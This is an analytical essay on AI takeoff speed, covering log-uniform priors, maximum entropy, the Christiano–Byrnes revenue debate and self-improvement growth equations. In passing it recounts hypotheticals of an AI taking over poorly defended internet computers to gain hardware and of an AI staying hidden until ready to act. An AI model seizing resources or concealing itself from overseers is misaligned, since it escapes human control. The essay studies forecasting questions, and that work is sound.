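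The speed at which AI services generate text is partly a commercial choice. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, services for human users generally aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token and use the idle capacity to serve other people at the same time. Davies and colleagues calculate that eight chips could give one user of a 70-billion-weight model 486 tokens a second. If the operator fills the same chips with users, each gets 43 tokens a second and the system produces 48,000 in total. An AI company could run one very fast AI as a researcher, but it would give up much of the chips' total output.

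Developers also give up speed for better answers. Claude Opus 5.5 takes 644 seconds to begin its answer at its highest setting and under 5 at its lowest, but its leaderboard score falls from 58 to 35. If it reasons as fast as it writes, it produces about 62,000 tokens in those 644 seconds, which would take a fast typist seven hours. Computer chess had a similar tradeoff. In 1997, a program on an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more time than a top grandmaster to play as well, and it took a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to match Garry Kasparov at normal speed. The first AI to reach human level in research could likewise be slow, because its developers would have used all their computing power to reach that level.

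These speeds can go back into Yudkowsky's comparison. Suppose one matrix multiplication in a model counts as one neural step. A model takes about 200 of them per token and a brain takes at most 200 steps a second, so the number of tokens a model writes per second is also, conveniently, its speed relative to the brain. A century of one person's uninterrupted thought would then take:

| Speed relative to the brain | Time for a century of thought |
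|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (clock against neuron) | 5 minutes |
| 1,663 (Celeris-1) | 22 days |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast) | 7 weeks |
| 97 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 1 year |

Nobody knows how much sequential thought a crossing would take, and a century is an arbitrary amount. The important result is the gap between the top row and the others, which is roughly four to five orders of magnitude, while Yudkowsky's whole band spans only four. A task that seems to take far less than a week when one compares clock speeds can land in the middle of the band at the speeds of real systems, before adding any time for experiments or training runs. Running thousands of copies would speed up work that can be divided, but it wouldn't shorten a chain in which each thought depends on the last.

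Serial speeds could still rise a long way. Davies and colleagues think hardware can easily pass 2,000 tokens a second per user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. At 10,000, the century would take under four days. The engineer proposed running a model around a million times as fast as a brain by building a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion weights he attributed to GPT-3.5. That is about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as an H100 has. Another commenter replied that signals take time to cross so much silicon, however fast each circuit is. The engineer answered that optical links between many smaller chips would deal with this, but he didn't expect anyone to build such a machine soon, because slower chips that share their circuits are more profitable for the same silicon and power.

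## The uniform prior on a logarithmic scale and the objections to it

Comparing a processor's speed with a neuron's can make a week seem long, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to take a week to pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence. To estimate that without evidence about how long the transition takes, Yudkowsky needs a rule for assigning probabilities to different durations. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he uses maximum entropy, which chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. He describes his forecast as "close to just stating a maximum-entropy prior", and his scale of durations runs from the Planck time to the age of the universe. Maximum entropy on this scale amounts to a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude in the range the same probability.

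### Where the 1/T rule comes from

John Norton's *Problems for Probability* explains that the principle of indifference is easy to apply to a die because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them with vigor. The time an AI takes to pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence doesn't divide into obvious equal cases like the faces of a die. Giving equal probability to equal lengths of time, so that an AI is as likely to finish in the fortieth year as in the first, can produce contradictions. The same problem arises with a square field whose sides are known only to be at most 100 metres long. If every length is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the sides are under 50 metres. If every area up to 10,000 square metres is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that the area is under 2,500 square metres. A field with sides under 50 metres is the same as one with an area under 2,500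 square metres, so the two probabilities should be equal.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed another rule for quantities that must be positive. The probability density should be proportional to one over the quantity, or 1/T for a crossing time T. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives Jeffreys's reason, which is that the rule has the same form whether one applies it to a quantity or to any power of it. For a square field with sides between 1 and 100 metres, applying the rule to the side length gives a 50% chance that the sides are under 10 metres, and applying it to the area gives the same chance that the area is under 100 square metres.

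Jaynes thought that this didn't go deep enough, and he derived the rule from what it means to be ignorant of a timescale. He imagined two observers whose watches run at different rates. They study the same process, and neither has any idea how fast it is. Jaynes worked with the rate of the process, but the steps are the same for a duration:

1. One watch shows a duration T and the other shows qT, where q is the ratio of their rates.
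2. The observers are describing the same event, so their densities f and g must satisfy f(T) = q × g(qT).
3. They know equally little, so f and g must be the same function, which gives f(T) = q × f(qT).
4. Setting T to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q for every positive q.

The density therefore has to be proportional to 1/T. The probability of a duration between a and b is then proportional to the logarithm of b/a, so a duration of one to ten hours is as likely as one of one to ten centuries.

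People usually say that the log-uniform prior doesn't depend on the unit of time. This needs care, because converting a uniform prior up to 1,000 years into seconds doesn't change the beliefs it describes either. Jaynes's condition is stricter. It requires people who have no idea of the scale to give the same probability to "the watch will show between 1 and 2" whether the watch counts minutes or hours. A log-uniform prior meets this condition, unlike a uniform one.

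Yudkowsky considers it an advantage that a uniform prior on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer whether he counts time in operations, seconds or centuries. He doesn't have to treat the year, a unit based on the Earth's orbit, as special.

### The probability of landing in the band

Under a log-uniform prior, the probability that a timescale falls between a week and a century is the width of that band divided by the width of the whole range, both measured in orders of magnitude. A century is 5,218 times as long as a week, so the band is 3.72 orders of magnitude wide. The range from the Planck time (about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds) to the age of the universe (about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds) is 60.9 orders of magnitude wide. Dividing 3.72 by 60.9 gives a probability of 6.1%.

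The following table compares this with three other priors:

| Prior for the crossing time | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, Planck time to age of the universe | 80.5% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Log-uniform, one second to age of the universe | 32.8% | 21.1% | 46.1% |
| Log-uniform, one hour to 1,000 years | 32.1% | 53.5% | 14.4% |
| Uniform in years, up to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

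Yudkowsky considered it improbable that an AI would take between a week and a century to pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence. His claim holds easily if the prior's range starts at the Planck time. If the range starts at one second, the AI will still probably take less than a week or more than a century, and more than a century is the likelier of the two. If the range runs from an hour to 1,000 years, the AI will more likely than not take between a week and a century. These three priors all have the same 1/T density and differ only in their endpoints. In general, the week-to-century band gets less than half the probability only if the range covers more than 7.4 orders of magnitude, and less than a tenth only if it covers more than 37.

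The limits of the range also affect which side of the band is more likely, a question that DanielLC thought needed further evidence. For a transition time outside the band, the chance that it is less than a week is 86% if the range starts at the Planck time, 42% if it starts at one second, and 69% if it runs from an hour to 1,000 years.

### Choosing the limits

Anyone who uses a uniform prior on a logarithmic scale has to choose an upper and a lower limit, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude above and below any duration. Without limits, giving them all the same probability makes the total infinite if that probability is positive and zero otherwise, when it should be one. Statisticians call such a prior improper.

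Jeffreys knew about the problem. He wrote in 1931 that the total probability could not be one "unless very small and very large values are excluded", and he thought they were, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008). In his *Theory of Probability* (1939), he suggested that letting the total be infinite could be convenient, but Robert and colleagues don't think this is correct.

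Scientists use the prior anyway. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, a review of these methods, treats it as an approximation to a proper prior that extends several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. The proper prior's exact limits usually stop mattering after a little data. Suppose a type of light bulb fails at random at a constant average rate, and a person who knows nothing about that rate sees one bulb fail after 1,000 hours. With Jeffreys's prior, the chance that the bulbs' average life is under 10,000 hours is e^-0.1, or about 90%. Capping the average life at a thousand years would give almost the same result as capping it at a billion.

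Nobody has yet timed a general AI passing from below to above human intelligence, so there is no equivalent of the first bulb to weaken the effect of the prior's limits. Anyone who uses the prior therefore has to justify the limits they choose.

The Planck time is hard to justify as the start of the range. A clock cycle at 2 GHz takes half a nanosecond, and 34 of the 61 orders of magnitude in Yudkowsky's range are shorter than that. His prior therefore implies a more than 50% chance that the AI will finish within a single clock cycle of its processor. If the range starts at one clock cycle instead, the probabilities are 56% for under a week, 14% for a week to a century and 30% for over a century. This is perhaps the fairest version of the argument, since Yudkowsky counts in operations and the smallest number of operations is one. The probability of a week to a century is still small, but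 it is more than twice what it was with the original range.

Jaynes would probably have rejected the Planck range. He wrote that changing the scale from the size of an atom to the size of our galaxy doesn't turn any problem "of earthly concern" into a completely equivalent one, so in practice people always have some prior knowledge of scale. An atom and the galaxy are about 31 orders of magnitude apart, which is half the width of Yudkowsky's range. Jaynes did think his reasoning still held within the range over which a person really is ignorant. For crossing times, finding that range means asking how quickly anyone could test an improved AI, or how long people would keep working on one that improved slowly. The log-uniform prior was attractive because it seemed to make such questions about the process unnecessary.

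### Indifference about something else

A person with no evidence could also be indifferent about the AI's speed instead of its crossing time. Speed here means crossings per year, so an AI that takes six months has a speed of two. If every speed between one crossing in 1,000 years and one crossing an hour is equally likely, the AI has a 99.4% chance of taking less than a week and a 0.6% chance of landing in the band. Another person with no evidence, who spreads the probability evenly over years, would put the chance of less than a week at 0.002%.

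Norton discusses a puzzle of this kind in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the chance that there is more water than wine is 2/3. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if every value of that ratio is equally likely, the chance that there is more water than wine is 1/3. The two descriptions are symmetrical, so there is no reason to prefer either.

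A log-uniform prior gives 1/2 in both cases. It also gives the same probabilities for crossing times whether one starts from durations or speeds, which is a good reason to prefer it to a uniform prior on either. But Norton points out that arbitrarily many other densities also treat the wine and the water symmetrically.

When a quantity is the product of two others, a log-uniform prior on the quantity gives different probabilities from log-uniform priors on its factors. An AI's crossing time, for example, is the number of rounds of self-improvement multiplied by the average time per round. Suppose there are between 1 and about 3,000 rounds, and each takes between an hour and about four months. The crossing time then lies between an hour and 1,000 years, as in the third row of the table. If the forecaster uses a log-uniform prior for each factor instead of for the crossing time itself, the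 chance of landing in the band rises from 54% to 75%.

This happens for the same reason that two dice add up to seven more often than to two. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, and more combinations give a middling sum than an extreme one. If the range runs from the Planck time to the age of the universe and both factors cover equal parts of it, the band's share falls from 6% to 4%, since the band is then far from the middle. So a forecaster can't be indifferent about both the two factors and their product, and has to decide which to be indifferent about.

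### What maximum entropy adds

Yudkowsky's appeal to maximum entropy may seem to separately support the logarithmic scale. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and changes the sign. In base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The maximum entropy rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that agree with what one knows.

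Jaynes, the rule's best-known advocate, had a good argument for it when the possible outcomes form a list. Over many repetitions of an experiment, the maximum-entropy probabilities match the frequencies that can arise in the most ways, given what is known. If only the list is known, every item gets the same probability.

Crossing times are continuous, so a forecaster has to divide them into bins before applying the maximum entropy rule, which gives each bin equal probability. One forecaster could divide the range from an hour to 1,000 years into a thousand bins, each about a year wide, and give each a thousandth of the probability. Another could divide the same range into seven bins, each about ten times as long as the one before, and give each a seventh. Both would have followed the rule correctly, but only the first would conclude that an AI will probably take centuries.

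Jaynes saw this difficulty and included it in the formula. For a continuous quantity, the entropy of a density p is

H = −∫ p(T) log [p(T)/m(T)] dT

where m is a base measure that says how finely the scale is divided at each point. If the forecaster knows only the upper and lower limits, the density with the highest entropy is m itself, rescaled to add up to one. If m is constant, the result is uniform in years, and if m is 1/T, it is log-uniform. Maximum entropy therefore returns whatever scale the forecaster put in. When Yudkowsky writes that human experience "distorts our metric on the answer space", he assumes that there is an undistorted metric, and the rule can't supply it.

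Jaynes looked for the base measure in symmetries. A well-shuffled pack of cards has an obvious symmetry, since swapping the names of any two cards leaves a player knowing as much as before. For durations, he relied on the two observers with their watches. Norton objects that the observers aren't in exactly the same position. If one watch counts minutes and the other seconds, both observers know that the first will show a sixtieth of the second's number. Norton grants that ignoring this difference is plausible, but he thinks a merely plausible symmetry justifies less than a perfect one.

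With AI, the asymmetry is much larger. Stretching every duration by a factor of 5,000 turns a one-week crossing into one of about a century. The two differ in more than length, because a century leaves time for people to build new chip factories, run out of money, pass laws and start rival projects, and any of these could change how long the AI takes.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected to his way of measuring possibilities. The reader was discussing the space of possible minds, which has an axis for each attribute, such as humorous or humorless. But "merely making an N-space does not tell us about what atoms there are", the reader wrote, or about what the atoms can do. A kind of mind is possible only if some arrangement of atoms can produce it. The same objection applies to crossing times. An axis spanning 61 orders of magnitude doesn't show that any physical process could carry an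 AI past the human level in a microsecond.

### Whether ignorance has a probability at all

Norton thinks that no probability distribution, whatever its base measure, can represent complete ignorance, and that the paradoxes come from insisting that one must.

Norton uses an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so the principle gives each country a probability of 1/3. But if the options are described as France or the British Isles, France gets 1/2. Norton's solution is to assign a single degree of belief, meaning "no idea", to every outcome that could be true or false. France gets it, and so does "Ireland or Great Britain", even though that covers two of the three countries.

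Symmetry arguments like Jaynes's run into a similar problem. The less a person knows, the more ways there are to redescribe the question so that it still looks the same to him, and each redescription restricts the prior. Norton shows that if a person knows only that a number lies between 0 and 1, no probability distribution can satisfy all the restrictions. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that the wine and water problem had this difficulty.

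If Norton is right, someone who knows nothing about crossing times can't say that the time will probably fall outside the band. They have no idea whether an AI will take between a week and a century, however narrow that band is. To infer a low probability from the band's narrowness, they must already know which divisions of the scale to treat as equally probable. Norton says that, in general, assigning equal probabilities is proper only when a person knows enough to pick the right division.

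One objection is that nobody can plan with "no idea". A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a fast takeoff needs some estimate of how likely one is. Some philosophers therefore represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A person who can't choose between the three log-uniform priors in the table could report that the chance of landing in the band is between 6% and 54%. That range is wide, but a planner can use it, and it doesn't support calling the band unlikely.

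### Attributing a log-uniform prediction to other people

A log-uniform distribution came up again in a 2023 online argument about money, but this time a critic of fast takeoff used it and a believer in fast takeoff objected.

The critic, Paul Christiano, argued that people who expect a slow takeoff are predicting that general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff are predicting a smaller figure, perhaps anywhere from $10 million (which might be ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion, a range of six orders of magnitude. Christiano estimated that revenue from large general systems would reach about $1 billion in 2023, two orders of magnitude into that range.

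If its prediction is spread evenly over the six orders of magnitude, fast takeoff implied a one-third chance that explosive growth would begin before revenue reached $1 billion. It hadn't, as slow takeoff had implied, so the odds should move towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely would now give slow takeoff 60%. If explosive growth still hadn't begun at $100 billion, two-thirds of the range would be ruled out, and the same person would give slow takeoff 75%. Christiano complained that believers in fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, weren't acknowledging this evidence.

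Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought fast takeoff more likely, told Christiano that this procedure wasn't valid because it attributed a prediction to him that he hadn't made. He compared himself to a physicist who believes in the law of conservation of energy. The law doesn't predict how long tritium takes to decay, but believing it doesn't commit the physicist to a log-uniform prediction from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe. The physicist would estimate the half-life from other knowledge of nuclear physics. Byrnes would likewise estimate AI revenue from what current systems can do and how large their markets are.

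Byrnes also illustrated such an estimate with the translation industry, which he put at about $60 billion a year. Tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so it should long have been obvious that AI far short of human generality could earn more than $1 billion a year. Reaching that figure was therefore no evidence against fast takeoff. Byrnes was in effect disputing the lower limit of Christiano's range. If the range starts at $1 billion, reaching $100 billion changes the odds by a factor of two instead of three.

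Christiano answered that Byrnes couldn't avoid making some prediction. He argued that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think weaker AI won't transform the world first, so some level of revenue would have to count against that view. If all of Byrnes's doubt lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, Christiano asked, "What principle makes an impact of $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible?" Byrnes said he would have to think more about where he expected current systems to level off, and later called this a useful exercise.

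Another participant offered a different defense of people who believe in fast takeoff. Some of them think there are two kinds of thinking, only one of which leads to general intelligence. They judge a system by which kind it shows, and their model doesn't include revenue. Even if Christiano's evidence was worth a factor of four, the participant argued, someone who had been very confident of a fast takeoff would still expect one. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much as one normally gets when comparing realistic views on a messy subject. Ten such factors are enough to lower a person's confidence from 99.9% to 50%, so that person can't keep ignoring them.

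Byrnes seems right that an opponent isn't entitled to fill a gap in someone's theory with a log-uniform distribution. But if having no view about revenue doesn't commit a person to an even spread over orders of magnitude, neither does having no view about crossing times, and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument depends on that commitment. Yudkowsky did at least choose the distribution himself. Christiano's reply also has force, because a forecaster who never commits to a distribution can't be shown wrong. Byrnes used "fast takeoff" to mean less than two years from the time when it is widely known how to build a general AI, which includes much of the band that Yudkowsky considered improbable.

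### The prior as a starting point

Yudkowsky could accept much of this criticism and still defend his approach, because a prior is only a starting point. He was criticizing forecasters who find a few years natural and a few hours absurd but can't say why. At the end of the post he recommends asking oneself, "What do you think you know, and why do you think you know it?" Someone who expects the crossing to take five years can answer that experiments are slow, but a forecaster who chose five years because it sounds like a normal length for a project has no answer and should probably take the short and the very long times more seriously.

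He also recommends imagining that the forecast fails, and asking how indignant one would feel. If the argument were really strong, the failure would feel like reading that Mars had started orbiting the Sun in squares or, less strongly, that banks were charging negative interest on loans. A reader replied that banks had already done so, "at least for a short while". The log-uniform argument doesn't pass this test. Even with the Planck time as the lower limit, the band has a 6% chance, which is too high for an outcome inside it to cause that much indignation.

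A failed prior can still be useful, as Jaynes shows with an example from physics. By 1900, physicists knew that the standard method of statistical mechanics, which amounts to maximizing entropy, gave wrong values for how much heat materials can hold. The errors meant that the method was missing a constraint, which turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, the basis of quantum theory. Similarly, if an AI took five years to pass the human level, that would suggest the log-uniform prior had left out some constraint. But physicists could measure heat capacities repeatedly before anything depended on the answer, whereas people have to decide how to prepare for AI before the first one passes the human level.

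The prior's value as a starting point also depends on how much evidence it takes to move it. Raising the band's probability from 6.1% to 50% takes evidence about 15 times as likely if the AI lands in the band as if it misses. Replacing the Planck range with one from an hour to 1,000 years has a slightly larger effect, equivalent to a factor of 18, or about four of Christiano's factors of two. The choice of limits, which Yudkowsky made in half a sentence, can therefore matter as much as a good deal of evidence.

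Forecasters have evidence about how fast hardware runs, how long experiments take and how quickly earlier programs passed the human level at particular tasks. Even a little evidence changes the result. Suppose someone keeps the log-uniform prior and the age of the universe as the upper limit, and adds only the assumption that no AI could make the transition in less than an hour. The chance of a transition taking between a week and a century then rises from 6% to 26%, and the chance of one taking less than a week falls from 80.5% to 16%.

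## The growth-equation version: progress dies out or explodes

Yudkowsky had another argument that doesn't start from a prior over durations. In *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008, also in the book of his debate with Hanson), he argued that self-improvement by its nature either stalls or runs away. If he was right, few AIs would take a middling time to pass the human level, whatever scale one used to measure it, and the objections to the log-uniform prior would matter much less.

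He began with two older processes. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the brains of human ancestors, and those brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains then built up a stock of knowledge that grew exponentially or faster. In both cases the thing doing the improving stayed much the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing doing the improving.

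Yudkowsky used bonds as an illustration. An investor who buys one bond and spends the interest collects the same amount each year, so the total collected grows in a straight line, y = m × t. If the investor puts the interest into more bonds, the equation becomes dy/dt = m × y, which gives compound growth. Yudkowsky thought that feeding a whole chain of such equations back into itself would have a more drastic effect. Progress should either "peter out rapidly", as improvements stop leading to further improvements, or "go FOOM". A soft takeoff would require an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

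In the comments he said that the AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole" and that people would see it as either hopelessly slow or explosively fast. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects his remarks on the subject, includes a stronger one from a post of 1 December 2008. In it, he was tempted to say that observed history rules out the kind of curve that would hit the keyhole, though he allowed a few loopholes, such as every curve changing completely just past the part we know about. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, which reposted that post for discussion, includes a summary in which the likelihood of human-scale progress is "unbelievably low".

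### Solving the equation

Economists often describe growth that feeds on itself with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The growth constant k sets the pace at the start. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, an AI that kept to its initial pace would add its whole starting capability again within a year. The returns exponent r says how the pace changes as the AI improves. Doubling A doubles the pace if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and raises it by only 41% if r is 0.5.

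To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and add up the time from the starting level of 1 to some later level A. For any r except 1, this gives

kt = (A^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r)

There are three cases:

- If r is below 1, A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r)). With r = 0.5, capability grows as the square of time. It never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, A = e^(kt), and each doubling takes the same time, 0.69/k.
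- If r is above 1, A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)). Each doubling is quicker than the last, and A goes to infinity at t = 1/((r − 1)k).

With k = 1 per year, a thousandfold gain takes the following times:

| r | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | never |
| 0.8 | 15 years | never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.9 years | 2 years |
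| 2 | 1.0 years | 1 year |

Growth times change smoothly around r = 1, where diminishing returns give way to increasing ones and where any keyhole between dying out and exploding should be. A thousandfold gain takes 7.2 years at r = 0.99 and 6.7 years at r = 1.01. The curve for r = 1.01 does go to infinity, but only after a hundred years, by which time the AI at r = 0.99 has improved by a factor of 10^30.

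All six times in the table are between a week and a century, the range Yudkowsky thought an AI's crossing time would fall outside. With k at 1 per year, the gain takes more than a century only if r is below about 0.4, and less than a week only if r is above about 53. At r = 53, an AI that doubled its capability would improve nine quadrillion times as fast as before. So for a gain of this size, the crossing takes months, years or decades under a very wide range of assumptions about diminishing or increasing returns.

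### What sets the pace

In this model, a thousandfold gain in a week mostly requires a large k, because the time a given gain takes is inversely proportional to k for any r. At r = 1, a thousandfold gain is ten doublings, so making it in a week means doubling every 17 hours, or a k of about 360 per year. With a k of 0.07 per year, the same gain would take a century.

These two values of k differ by the same factor as a week and a century. That range would still be narrow under a log-uniform prior on k spanning dozens of orders of magnitude, but anyone using that prior would have to justify its limits, just as they would for the log-uniform prior on duration.

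A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that the constant m in the bond equation can take any value, so there is no special keyhole value and "no line between fast and slow", and the equation means little until somebody estimates the growth rate. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself describes a feedback loop that neither dies out nor explodes. An investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest reinvests 80% of the interest, so the money grows at 4% a year and takes 173 years to become $100 million.

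Yudkowsky could answer that an AI would get better at finding improvements, whereas a bond's interest rate doesn't rise when the investor gets richer. That is a reason to expect r above 1. But when k is 1 per year, the table's rows with r above 1 still give timescales of years, so he would also need a reason to expect a large k.

His claim is more plausible if improvements work like a chain reaction, and *Hard Takeoff* compares the AI to a pile of uranium. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements in the next round. One improvement then leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process stops. If each leads to 1.1 instead, the number grows without limit. This model does have a sharp threshold at 1, and an AI is unlikely to be exactly there. But growth above the threshold isn't necessarily fast. At 1.1 per round, a thousandfold increase takes 72 rounds, which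 is ten weeks if a round takes a day and 18 years if it takes three months.

One writer on LessWrong later tried to estimate the growth rate. The writer imagined that in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI becomes as good at AI research as everyone in the field put together. Each year it then adds a year's worth of research to the existing 80 years' worth, which is growth of 1.25% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about 550 years. A reader objected that the human rate is a poor guide because an AI can upgrade its own mind and human researchers can't. The writer also assumed that an AI with twice the hardware improves twice as fast. Yudkowsky had suggested that a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Together, these assumptions reduce the 550 years to 40 days, which is alarmingly short but still inside the band.

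Another example in *Hard Takeoff* also starts with a sudden gain in hardware. An AI running on a thousand processors needs another fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. He expected further acceleration because every later improvement would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, but the amount depends on the numbers he declined to estimate.

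### Negative feedback and the asteroid

Phil Goetz, a reader signing as Phil_Goetz6, called the keyhole claim the most important and controversial part of Yudkowsky's case. He understood the intuition but found it convincing only if no part of the process created negative feedback that slowed growth. A herd of deer, for example, faces such feedback when it eats its food supply.

Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out in the form required. He suspected that governments and bureaucracies slow economic growth, but blamed this on people being stupid and having conflicting incentives. He asked why an AI that ran into such a mechanism wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism".

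Goetz compared this to a tribesman's expectation that good government will solve all problems. In his view, societies and AIs both expand until they are as complex as they can manage, and their members are then again not quite clever enough to predict the effects of their actions. A smarter AI would have to improve a more complicated version of itself.

This is a reasonable mechanism, though it may affect where growth ends more than how long it takes to get going. Suppose r is 1, k is 1 per year, and complexity slows the AI until it levels off at 1,000 times its starting capability. The standard equation for this is dA/dt = A − A²/1000. The AI reaches 500 times its starting level after 6.9 years, compared with 6.2 years if nothing slowed it down. Negative feedback would have to be strong from early on to turn a week into several years.

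Goetz also argued that people who keep working on one subject, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get only logarithmic returns, so steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. He inferred that an AI studying how to improve itself would get logarithmic returns too. If so, progress would be closer to Yudkowsky's flatline than to a soft takeoff. Suppose an AI's capability rises with the logarithm of its total past effort, it puts in effort in proportion to its capability, and it starts at the same pace as the AIs in the table. It would double its capability in 1.1 years but need more than 900 years for a tenfold gain. For the AI to keep improving at a useful pace for decades, its returns would have to diminish less steeply, or somebody would have to keep supplying it with more hardware.

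Yudkowsky had written that real life would include so many jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, and that he therefore made only qualitative predictions. Goetz replied that someone who can't make quantitative predictions has no grounds for saying that a FOOM could take an hour or a day but not six months.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of the asteroid Apophis. Near the Earth there are small regions of space, called keyholes, where the Earth's gravity would bend a passing asteroid's path just enough to make it hit the Earth on a later orbit. He said that predicting exactly where Apophis will go is a separate problem from estimating the size of the keyhole.

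He was right that they are different problems, but the size of a keyhole isn't enough to give a probability. Astronomers also need to know how widely the asteroid's possible paths are spread. A keyhole one kilometre wide is a serious worry if they have narrowed the asteroid's position to a few kilometres, but not if they have narrowed it only to a million. They calculate the spread from telescope measurements and the laws of motion, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for an AI's growth rate. At r = 1, a thousandfold gain takes six months if k is about 14 per year, and his argument doesn't show that such values are rare.

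Another reader agreed with Yudkowsky that six months was probably too long, but said people might not be able to respond even then, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. If so, the duration matters less than whether anyone notices. Goetz took "hard takeoff" to mean FOOM without warning, but thought there could be a lot of warning. Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM when an AI understood its own field well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook. People might watch AIs approach that level for years or decades, and even after reaching it, an AI would depend on people for a time to build its parts.

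Goetz wanted equations with specific numbers. He pointed out that human culture also rewrites itself, but with "constant and long generation times", while a self-improving AI might keep halving the time each generation takes. He wrote that a comparison of the two could account for this difference, but he hadn't seen one that did.

### When growth reaches infinity

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supplies much of the mathematics that the 2008 debate lacked. Ord asks when a self-improving AI would grow faster than exponentially, and when its growth would have a vertical asymptote, meaning that it would reach infinity by a definite date.

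He begins with dA/dt = kA^r and explains how economists get an r above 1 from a theory with diminishing returns. In the model they borrow, technology grows in proportion to the number of researchers raised to a power λ, multiplied by the existing technology raised to a power 1 − β. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive, because people find the easy ideas first. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and A is their efficiency, then research labour is proportional to A. Multiplying the two powers gives r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. With invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r would be 1.2.

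Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes that capability would literally become infinite. A curve with an asymptote can still best describe a long stretch of growth before something stops it, as an exponential can for bacteria in a dish.

He then replaces kA^r with any function f(A). An AI improving at a pace f(A) takes a time dA/f(A) to make a small gain dA, so the time it takes to go from its starting level A₀ to infinity is

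t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) stays positive, the curve has a vertical asymptote exactly when this total time is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A², the total from a start of A = 1 is one unit of time. If f(A) = A, each tenfold increase takes the same 2.3 units. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these increases, so the AI never gets there.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. Each factor of ten takes less time than the one before, but the times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite. Capability follows A₀^(e^t), so its logarithm grows exponentially. Multiplying by log log A as well makes growth faster still, again without an asymptote, and the same holds for log log log A and so on. But raising the last factor to any power above 1, as in A(log A)^1.01, brings the asymptote back.

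Whether a growth curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI passes any particular level. An AI that follows the A log A curve and starts at the same growth rate as those in the table, 1 per year, improves a thousandfold in 2.1 years. The AI with r = 1.2 takes 3.7 years, even though its curve has an asymptote. The first AI stays ahead until both have improved by a factor of about 10^64.

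Economists call r = 1 a knife-edge, because a value drawn at random would almost never be exactly 1. By that reasoning, A log A is on "the edge of the edge of the knife", but Ord points out that this depends on the assumed equation. Assuming the form kA^r rules out A log A from the start, but someone who doesn't know the form of the equation can give it some chance. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, their combined contribution is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form for similar reasons. Ord still considers it a narrow case, since duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth below it.

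Yudkowsky's argument about the "exactly right law of diminishing returns" has the same weakness as the knife-edge claim. How rare such a law is depends on which laws one considers and how probable one takes each to be, so choosing a family of equations raises the same problem as choosing a scale for durations.

### The time each round takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps that short hardly matter, but in AI each one could take months or years.

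If f(A) is now the gain in one round, the equation becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

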